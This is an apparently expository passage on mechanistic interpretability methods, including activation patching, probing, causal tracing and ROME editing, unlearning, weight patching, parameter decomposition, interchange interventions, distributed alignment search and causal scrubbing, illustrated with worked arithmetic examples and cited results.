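A researcher patches each part in turn, using "4+5 is equal to" as the contrast prompt. Patching the early head supplies 4 instead of 2, so the MLP computes 4+5 and the answer becomes 9. Patching the MLP or the late head supplies the finished sum, so the answer again becomes 9. All three parts get the maximum score, so the researcher cannot tell from the scores which part does the addition, even though the scores are exact.

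A contrast prompt that changes both numbers does help. The right answer to "4+1 is equal to" is 5, and patching now gives different results:

| Part patched | Answer with "4+5" as contrast | Answer with "4+1" as contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Early head (copies $a$) | 9 | 9 |
| MLP (adds) | 9 | 5 |
| Late head (copies the sum) | 9 | 5 |

The model should output 9 if the patch replaced $a$ and the model then added the original $b$, although 9 is not the right answer to either prompt in the last column. An output of 5 means that the patch replaced a finished sum. The computation therefore lies between the early head and the output of the MLP.

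In a real model, the researcher repeats this test at each layer. They replace one input's value with its value from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as predicted, then do the same with the result. Swapping an input changes the answer only before the computation, and swapping the result changes it only afterward, once the result exists. The researcher can score each layer by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Researchers studying how language models add have looked for the layer where the answer stops depending on the stored inputs and starts depending on the stored sum.

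A probe would not reliably find this changeover. Layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so a probe may still recover $a$ long after the model last uses it. If $a$ and $b$ occupy the same activation vector, the swap test requires finding a subspace that holds only one of them. The changeover may also be spread over several layers, so that no single layer does the computation. Even a sharp changeover only suggests where the procedure is stored. The MLP's weights are the obvious place to look, but an earlier layer may have encoded the numbers in a form that makes adding them easy.

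### Base-digit extraction

A probe can find every intermediate variable of a plausible algorithm in a place where the model's answer does not depend on them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated this with transformers that they trained to convert numbers to other bases. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model must return one digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

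$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and mod means taking the remainder. For example, 100 is $6 \times 16 + 4$, so its base-16 digits are 4 at position 0 and 6 at position 1. The model writes these as 04 and 06.

A candidate algorithm follows the formula in four steps: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by $B$. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer networks on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They tested the networks on number-base pairs that were absent from training, although each number and each base had appeared there in other pairs. The average accuracy was 99.83%.

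They then trained linear probes to predict the quantities in the formula and measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the prompts they analysed, $D$ comes after $N$ and $B$, so its position can hold quantities that depend on all three.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ of the probe | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone | Largest gain from training |
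|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| $N/B^D$, exact or rounded down | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The fourth column shows how well a linear formula predicts each quantity directly from the three numbers. These results are much lower, so the quantities are easier to read from the network's activations than from the numbers themselves. The variables also become readable in roughly the order of the candidate algorithm's steps. Someone who had only the probe results might well conclude that the model follows the candidate algorithm.

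However, the probes also did well on untrained networks. The last column shows how much training closed the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score of 1. For example, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would close half the gap. For the quotients, training never closed more than a third of the gap at the position of $D$, so the probe could find most of what it found there without any training of the network. Darade and Thorat suggest that the architecture, the way the numbers split into tokens and the structure of the data can make such quantities readable. The probing data also contained at most ten bases, so a probe could do well on $B^D$ by memorising a value for each combination of $B$ and $D$.

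To find out what the model uses, they first blocked attention from the output positions to the position of $D$ at chosen layers, leaving all other attention unchanged.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8 |
| 0 | 99.8 |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1 |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9 |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8 |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0 |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1 |
| All | 32.1 |

When all layers are blocked, no information about which digit the prompt asks for can reach the outputs. Most of this information evidently passes early, and layer 1 matters most. Attention in layer 1 reads the state at the position of $D$ after layer 0, before the quotients are most readable. But the quotients are already quite readable by then, so the ablations don't rule out that the outputs depend on them.

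Darade and Thorat distinguished the two possibilities by patching. An attention head gives each position a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. They replaced the keys and values that the outputs receive from the position of $D$ with those from a donor prompt, and left the rest of the run unchanged, including the activations at the position of $D$.

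Take $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, for which the answer is 15, and a donor that differs only in having $N=100$. If the outputs receive a rounded quotient from the position of $D$, the patch gives them 6 instead of 15, and the answer should change to 06. If they receive only the value of $D$, nothing should change, because both prompts have the same $D$. With patches at every layer, the results were:

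| Donor differs only in | Original answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100 | 0 |
| $B$ | 100 | 0 |
| $D$ | 0 | 99.84 |

The outputs therefore receive the value of $D$ from this position, since a quotient or a power of $B$ would have carried over changes in $B$. When the donor differed in $D$, patching layer 1 alone gave the donor's answer 67.6% of the time, so this layer carries much of the information but not all of it.

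The model might still have combined the three numbers somewhere else before the output. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task, working backwards from the output and keeping links whose removal reduced accuracy. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the links and reached 93.4% accuracy. $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the output positions by mostly separate routes in these circuits. Of the 18 connections between positions that appeared in any of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three. Repeating the search with different thresholds found no stable connection that would combine the numbers earlier.

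These experiments rule out only the version of the staged algorithm in which the networks compute the quotient at the position of $D$ and send it to the output. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions once the three numbers arrive, so the networks could carry out all four steps there or do something quite different. The circuit search also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the only one or the smallest. Because the networks are small and specialised, the study can't show how often probe results are misleading in large language models. It does show that an account of what one part of a network sends to another can be wrong despite good probe results and near-perfect accuracy.

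### Heads that read a strategy and heads that carry it out

Patching at different positions can also separate the stages of a longer piece of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues changed the search order in worked examples of logic problems, then patched the attention heads at two positions. They found heads that read the search strategy by patching at the tokens that differ between the examples, and heads that apply it by patching at the token just before the model chooses its next fact.

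They did the same for facts and rules. In all four 4- to 14-billion-parameter models they tested, the heads that read information were mostly in earlier layers than the heads that made decisions. Among the decision heads, those that check which rules' conditions hold came first, followed by those that apply the search strategy, those that choose a fact and a rule, and those that determine whether the step needs another fact. Choosing a rule depended on very few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

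Switching off about 3% of the heads, chosen for their roles in reading and selecting facts and rules, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy much less. On the benchmark ProntoQA, where every answer is true or false, one model's accuracy fell to 44.6%, which is no better than guessing. The same heads also mattered for general knowledge questions, though less, so they are not used only for logic.

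The evidence about the search strategy is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues did not choose any of the ablated heads for their role in the strategy, so the only evidence for the strategy heads comes from patching. A head that affects the choice of the next fact may compute what the strategy requires, or it may copy a result from an earlier layer, as the late head does in the addition example. The unscored MLP layers could also be doing the computation between heads.

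The strategy in these experiments comes from the prompt. The weights do not have to store breadth-first search itself, but they must store some way to recognise a search order in examples and apply it to a new problem. The patching results show which heads take part in this process, but not which weights make it possible.

### Tracing facts and editing them

The most thorough comparison of use and storage comes from research on facts. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which is a form of denoising. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activation $v_{t,\ell}$ at one position $t$ and layer $\ell$, and measure how much of the probability returns:

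$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised prompt}, v_{t,\ell}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised prompt})$$

In practice, Meng and colleagues restore several neighbouring layers together. For MLP layers, the effects were largest on average in the early and middle layers, and they took this as a guide to where the model stores facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of one of these layers. Such a matrix responds to a single input direction and writes to a single output direction, so the edit can ideally affect one subject without changing others.

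If tracing finds where a fact is stored, then editing should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, had completed correctly. They used ROME at nine different layers to replace each fact with a false one, and scored each edit by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

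where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

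One reason to be careful with these figures is that ROME nearly always succeeded, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left related subjects unchanged. The results also held for another model, another dataset and other editing methods, so ROME's high success rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

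Replacing a fact may be the wrong kind of edit for this comparison, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, restoring the answer that the noised prompt had produced, and training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. The last edit most closely resembles causal tracing and gave the strongest relationship, but even there, tracing explained only about 3 percentage points of extra variation.

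### Replies and later evidence on editing

Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has gathered over many others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing is evidence about where the model uses a fact, and ROME's success at a layer is evidence that the layer can influence the answer. Neither establishes that the layer's weights store the original fact.

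The same argument undermines the common practice of confirming a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined a method that makes a model more truthful by adjusting 16 attention heads, selected with probes. Once the edits were optimised for their locations, editing random heads worked just as well as editing the selected ones. The study also found several single heads that each produced the effect when edited alone, so the result may not be just a matter of 16 heads being enough to control any behaviour. Like a circuit's faithfulness, a successful edit therefore needs a control, which here means checking that equally optimised edits in other places achieve less.

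*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation by arguing that researchers had been locating the wrong stage. To recall which sport an athlete plays, a model first looks up information about the athlete, and later parts extract the sport from it. Causal tracing and attribution patching score parts by their effect on the output, so they may pick out the extraction stage. An edit there leaves the fact in the residual stream, where another kind of question could still retrieve it. The study instead used probes to find the lookup stage, where the sport first becomes readable, and predicted that edits to the MLP layers there would be more robust. This is a reasonable answer to Hase and colleagues, because their scores measured only how well an edit changed the model's answers, not whether someone could still extract the old fact.

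### Knowledge planted in known weights

A direct test needs facts whose location the researcher knows independently. Without them, checking one localisation method against another shows only that the two agree, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out. In earlier work on memorised text, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) created known locations by fine-tuning only selected neurons on particular passages. They also used attribution methods to look for the neurons responsible for memorised passages, and the methods picked out many of the same neurons for different passages. Such neurons may help a model to recite text in general without storing any one passage.

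Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details of invented people in language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and trained on each group's data by changing only a random 5% of the eligible weights, drawn separately for each group. They then applied unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget selected data, and checked which weights these methods changed. They used AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well the changed weights matched the weights assigned to that data.

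SimNPO suppressed email addresses in the smaller model better than any other unlearning method, but it scored only 0.515, which means it changed weights almost without regard to where the addresses were stored. A simpler method that was allowed to change only the weights storing the addresses scored 0.915. That high score follows largely from the restriction, but the restricted method also made forgetting harder to undo. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, the model leaked fewer of the forgotten addresses than with any other method. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the restricted method had no such advantage over SimNPO.

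Another experiment with planted facts had a different result. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted facts into a 7-billion-parameter model through either its own weights or a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model to fine-tune it with less computation. A storage score identified very well which of the two held a fact, with an AUROC of 0.981. But when the researchers tried to remove 36 facts, editing the adapter worked better for 35 of them. The place where the fact was stored was the better place to edit in only 17 of the 36 cases.

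A match in about half of the cases is expected if half of the facts were stored in each place and one place was nearly always easier to edit. The experiment therefore shows that ease of editing can outweigh storage, but it doesn't show that storage never matters. The best place to edit also depends on the training objective. When Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of weights for two closely related unlearning objectives, the overlap between the sets was only about 0.14. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that the difficulty of unlearning also depends on how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the rest of the model's knowledge. With the same data and methods, models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

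The results of the two experiments with planted facts are compatible, because changing the weights that store a fact can remove it more permanently, while changing other weights may be an easier way to stop the model from stating it. Whether an edit succeeds is therefore poor evidence about whether the edited weights store an algorithm.

### Swapping weights between models

Activation patching changes a component's output, so it can't distinguish a component that computes a result from one that relays it. Swapping weights between models can make that distinction. Suppose two models copy numbers in the same way, but one MLP layer adds in the first model and subtracts in the second. On the same prompt, swapping the copying heads' weights changes neither model's answer, while swapping the MLP's weights makes the first model subtract and the second add.

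Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used this idea to study how language models follow instructions such as writing only in capital letters. They moved the weights of single attention heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into the base model it came from. To measure the effect, they used the similarity $F$ between the model's internal state and a direction associated with following the instruction:

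$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned weights in } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

If $F$ is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the tuned one, a neuron whose weights raise $F$ to 0.35 restores a quarter of the difference.

For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching found mainly heads and neurons in the middle layers, while weight patching found neurons in early layers. The two sets overlapped little. Switching off a few of the heads found by activation patching did severe damage, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. The early neurons found by weight patching did much better on both tests.

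The researchers then traced which neurons feed into the heads found by activation patching. On average across the top 20 heads, about half of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, rising to 78% for the best-matching head. The averages for other tasks were mostly lower. The overlap supports the view that early neurons detect the instruction, middle-layer heads gather and pass on the signal, and later neurons turn it into words.

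Weight patching can find only what differs between the two models, so any part of the procedure that the base model already has will score zero, however essential it is. The researchers also swapped only two of the four weight matrices in each head, because some models share the other two between heads, so the method may underestimate what heads store. Finally, few pairs of models differ in exactly one ability, so weights that score highly may reflect other changes from fine-tuning.

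### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for storage in a single model, without a second one for comparison. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model for the first time. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

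A piece responds to activations along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method trains the pieces to meet four objectives:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, removing the other pieces in any combination leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each piece is simple. The rank-one form helps with this, as does a penalty on pieces that the model needs too often.

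To decide which pieces an input needs, a separate network gives each one an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The training process then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ and compares the outputs:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 must stay unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. Some of the $m_c$ are random, and others are found by searching for the most damaging combination.

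Testing combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test would discard the pair. Removing either one alone changes the activation by 5, so this method counts both as necessary. This kind of attribution connects storage with use by identifying the stored pieces that matter on a particular input.

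Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 played an appreciable role, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token. Allowing for more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries tend to split their features into narrower ones. This suggests that the pieces reflect something about the model and not just the researchers' settings. Many were easy to interpret, such as one in the second attention layer that responds to words like "and", "or" and "but".

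The decomposition is far from exact. With all the pieces but without the remainder, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces judged necessary for each input, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The third objective was also only partly met. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the output no longer resembled the original. Braun and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such attack, but the result makes it hard to say that a piece plays no part on a given input.

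As a practical test, the researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing the relevant pieces by hand. Edits to random places can also succeed, so the change in behaviour is less informative than the researchers' ability to predict which change to the weights would produce it.

Most of the pieces that determine where the model attends had weights in several attention heads. For behaviours such as attending to the previous token, Braun and colleagues traced how the heads carry them out together. If larger models also store a single procedure across several heads, scoring heads one at a time can make each head look less important than the procedure is.

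## Testing candidate algorithms at the location

Importance scores, circuits and weight decompositions can show which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, but not which procedure those parts carry out. To identify the procedure, a researcher needs to write out candidate algorithms and run an experiment for which they predict different answers.

### Where candidates come from

Many candidates are textbook procedures, such as the four-step method for extracting a digit. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues took their candidate from logic. They had trained BERT to judge the relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The program that generated the correct labels works out how each phrase in one sentence relates to the matching phrase in the other, then combines these relations step by step. The researchers could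 therefore ask whether BERT computes the same relations between phrases.

Other candidates come from patterns in the located parts. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name appeared first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. This suggests a candidate algorithm that finds the position of the repeated name and then copies the other name. The researcher should test a candidate on different prompts from the ones that suggested it.

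A newer source is software that extracts a program from a trained transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, used a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Their method has three stages:

1. Rewrite the transformer as an equivalent program whose basic variables are tokens and positions. Every route through the network becomes a separate variable, so the program can be enormous.
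2. Remove the lines that have little effect on the output.
3. Replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple operations, such as "find the positions with the same token", wherever this preserves the behaviour.

For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first stage produced a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which calculate each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share.

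Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. At least one model still worked on the longer strings for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The method succeeded on all eight of these tasks and 9 of the languages. It failed on the other six tasks and languages, for which no model worked on the longer strings.

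The method works only on transformers whose layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear step. Huang and colleagues have not applied it to large language models. They extracted two different programs for one task, copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring characters occurs twice. So a program extracted from a small transformer is only a candidate for what a language model does on the same task.

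### From a candidate to a prediction

The researcher next turns the candidate into a causal model, which Geiger, Harding and Icard define as a list of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that computes it from others. For the candidate that adds $a$ and $b$ first, the functions are $p = a+b$ and $y = p+c$. To intervene on $p$, the researcher replaces its function with a fixed value. If $p$ is set to 9, the output is $9+c$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

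The researcher also needs an alignment map from activations to values of $p$. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, two units compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. The variable "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same" is true when the two units have equal values. For example, inputs of 3 and 3 give (0, 0), so the variable is true, while inputs of 3 and 5 give (0, 2), so it is false.

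An interchange intervention then tests the candidate and the map together. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source:

1. Run the candidate on the source and note the value of $p$.
2. Run the candidate on the base with that value of $p$ substituted. The output is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that stand for $p$.
4. Run the network on the base with those activations substituted, and compare its output with the prediction.

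Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree. If $P$ is the set of pairs, $x$ the base and $x'$ the source, then

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in P} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\, N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C_{p \leftarrow x'}(x) \,\bigr]$$

where $N_{L \leftarrow x'}$ is the network with the activations at location $L$ taken from the source, $C_{p \leftarrow x'}$ is the candidate with $p$ taken from the source, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

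This test changes the network in the same way as activation patching, but its standard for success is stricter. If a patch changes the answer from 6 to 10, activation patching gives the location a high importance score, but this test counts the result as a failure if the candidate predicted 12. According to Méloux and colleagues, an IIA of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the candidate and the network, but researchers test only a sample of them in practice.

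For candidate algorithms with several steps, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the substituted value comes from a run that already contains a substitution. These test whether later steps still follow the algorithm when an earlier one has been changed.

### Choosing inputs for the sum of three numbers

Whether a test can distinguish the two candidates depends on the inputs. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, the answer is 6. If the source is (4, 5, 7), substituting its $a+b$ gives $4+5+3=12$, while substituting its $b+c$ gives $1+5+7=13$, so this pair can distinguish them. The table shows the predictions for this source and two others.

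| Source | Swap $a+b$ | Swap $b+c$ | Swap $a+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (4, 6, 8) | 13 | 15 | 14 |

Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method in 2021 with the source input (4, 5, 6). Each number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base input, so replacing any two adds 6 to the answer. An output of 12 therefore would not show which partial sum the network had formed. The source (4, 5, 7) still can't distinguish $b+c$ from $a+c$, because $a$ and $b$ both rise by 3.

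With (4, 6, 8), the three numbers rise by 3, 4 and 5, so swapping any combination of them gives a different answer. Swapping $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone gives 9, 10 or 11, and swapping all three gives 18. An answer that contradicts the candidate algorithm still suggests what the activations contain.

If the researcher draws numbers from 1 to 10 at random, the candidates $a+b$ and $b+c$ predict the same answer for about 7% of pairs. A location that perfectly represents $a+b$ would therefore score about 7% for the wrong candidate, $b+c$. In a task with only two possible answers, accidental agreement is much more common.

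The test should use pairs for which the candidates' predictions differ from one another and from the answers to both the base and the source. If a prediction matches the base's answer, activations that the network ignores will pass the test. If it matches the source's answer, a late location that holds only the finished sum will pass.

Geiger and colleagues call a pair "impactful" if the candidate predicts that the swap will change the answer. The other pairs can show whether the location carries anything besides $a+b$. With (2, 1, 9) as the source, $a+b$ is 3 in both inputs, so the answer should stay at 6. If it becomes 12, the location also carries $c$. These pairs need a separate score because a location that the model ignores would pass all of them.

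### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS for candidates that fail only because the researcher looked along the wrong coordinates. They illustrate it with a network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$$

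The network is right on all four possible inputs. The simplest candidate algorithm has one variable for $x_1$ and another for $x_2$. One test of whether $h_1$ holds $x_1$ uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If it does, replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's should make the network output true. But $h_1$ is 0.60 in the source and $h_2$ is 0.94 in the base, and their sum of 1.54 is too low, so the network outputs false.

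The candidate fits after we rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees. The new coordinate $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ equals $x_1$, and $-0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$ equals $x_2$. Swapping the first new coordinate and rotating back gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is true, as predicted.

DAS learns the rotation $R$ by gradient descent. The swapped activation is

$$\hat h = R^{\top}\bigl[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr]$$

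where $D$ selects the $k$ rotated coordinates that stand for the variable. Training adjusts $R$ to make the candidate's predictions more probable and leaves the network's own weights alone. The researcher has to choose $k$, but Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, learns how many coordinates to use.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the network that compares two pairs of objects by whether the objects within each pair are the same or different. The table shows the IIA for three candidates in a network with 16 units per layer. The last column shows the best result from searching groups of neurons in layer 1 without a rotation.

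| Intermediate variables in the candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relation within each pair | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The relation within the first pair only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Since there are only two answers, a score near 0.5 is no better than chance. The first candidate fits perfectly in layer 1 but not in later layers, presumably because the network has combined the two relations by then. These scores come from the data the researchers used to train the rotation, which could inflate them. But the third candidate had the same advantage and still scored near chance.

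Their second experiment shows why even a perfect score may need a further check. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word has changed, such as "taxi" to "car". A candidate algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 100% in layer 9. They then trained a second rotation within the subspace they had found, and separated it into representations of the two words with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT had gathered the two words at this location but had not yet compared them. The same check scored about 51% in the network that compared pairs of objects, so that network had computed the relation.

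The equivalent check for the sum of three numbers is to swap only $a$ within the location. If the source is (4, 6, 8), an answer of 9 means the location still holds $a$ and $b$ separately.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear map can align any candidate algorithm with a network. This is why it is important to restrict DAS to rotations.

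### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention swaps the activations for one variable and leaves the rest of the network processing the base. It can therefore miss information that reaches the answer by a route the candidate leaves out. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, developed a test that replaces as much of the network's activity as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output and makes two kinds of replacement:

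- If an activation is supposed to represent a variable, the test takes its value from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
- If an activation is supposed to be irrelevant, the test takes its value from any random input.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one location carries $a+b$, another carries $c$, and no other location matters. On the input (1, 2, 3), the test might take the first activation from (2, 1, 9), the second from (7, 5, 3) and all the others from (8, 4, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still 6. If the first location carries only $a$, and $b$ travels through a location the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the answer becomes $2+4+3=9$.

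Chan and colleagues measure the result by the share of the model's loss, or prediction error, that the hypothesis accounts for:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the model's outputs relative to the correct answers. If $L_{\text{random}}$ is 1.2, the model's own loss is 0.2, and the loss after scrubbing is 0.5, then the hypothesis recovers $(1.2 - 0.5)/(1.2 - 0.2) = 70\%$ of the difference between the random loss and the model's own. When Chan and colleagues scrubbed a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, their broad account held up well, but some of their detailed claims about how the model represents information did not.

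The two tests can detect different mistakes. Interchange interventions can reject a wrong variable because the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer. In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay the same, and the test can reject a hypothesis that leaves out something the model depends on. But a hypothesis in which every detail of the input matters allows no replacements, so it always passes. Scrubbing also can't distinguish $a+b$ from $20-(a+b)$, because any inputs that have the same value for one also have the same value for the other.

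Chan and colleagues warn that a false hypothesis can pass if the random replacements happen to hide its error. They recommend something like adversarial validation, in which someone looks for replacements that the hypothesis allows but that damage the model's performance.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda object that DAS can find directions the model doesn't normally use, as it did for memorised facts. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$:

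$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0.

Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has used the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, but the output is the same as it would be if the direction carried the input.

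Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity are disconnected from the layer's output. They check a direction by removing its disconnected component and patching along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction probably depended on a dormant pathway.

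They ran this check on the IOI task, using DAS to look for a single direction that encodes which name comes first, both in the MLP activations of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. The first results column shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
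|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, disconnected component removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, disconnected component removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a large effect on the logits, even though patching the whole layer did not help at all. Most of that effect disappeared in the check, while the direction in the residual stream passed it. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject DAS, but they want evidence beyond the change in the output.

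In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) made three main points in defense of DAS, which several of them had helped develop.

First, they argue that the check can reject a good direction. In the copying network, $h_3$ is the direction that everyone accepts. Removing its disconnected component, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching from 5 into 1 with only this remaining vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, but that result depends on leaving the vector at its short length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives the full 5. The rescaled check also gives 5 for the suspicious direction, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output, so the example can't show whether the check is sound.

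Wu and colleagues' stronger, more general point is that activations usually vary across inputs partly along directions that later weights ignore. A faithful direction may therefore have a disconnected component, and finding such a component is not evidence of a mistake.

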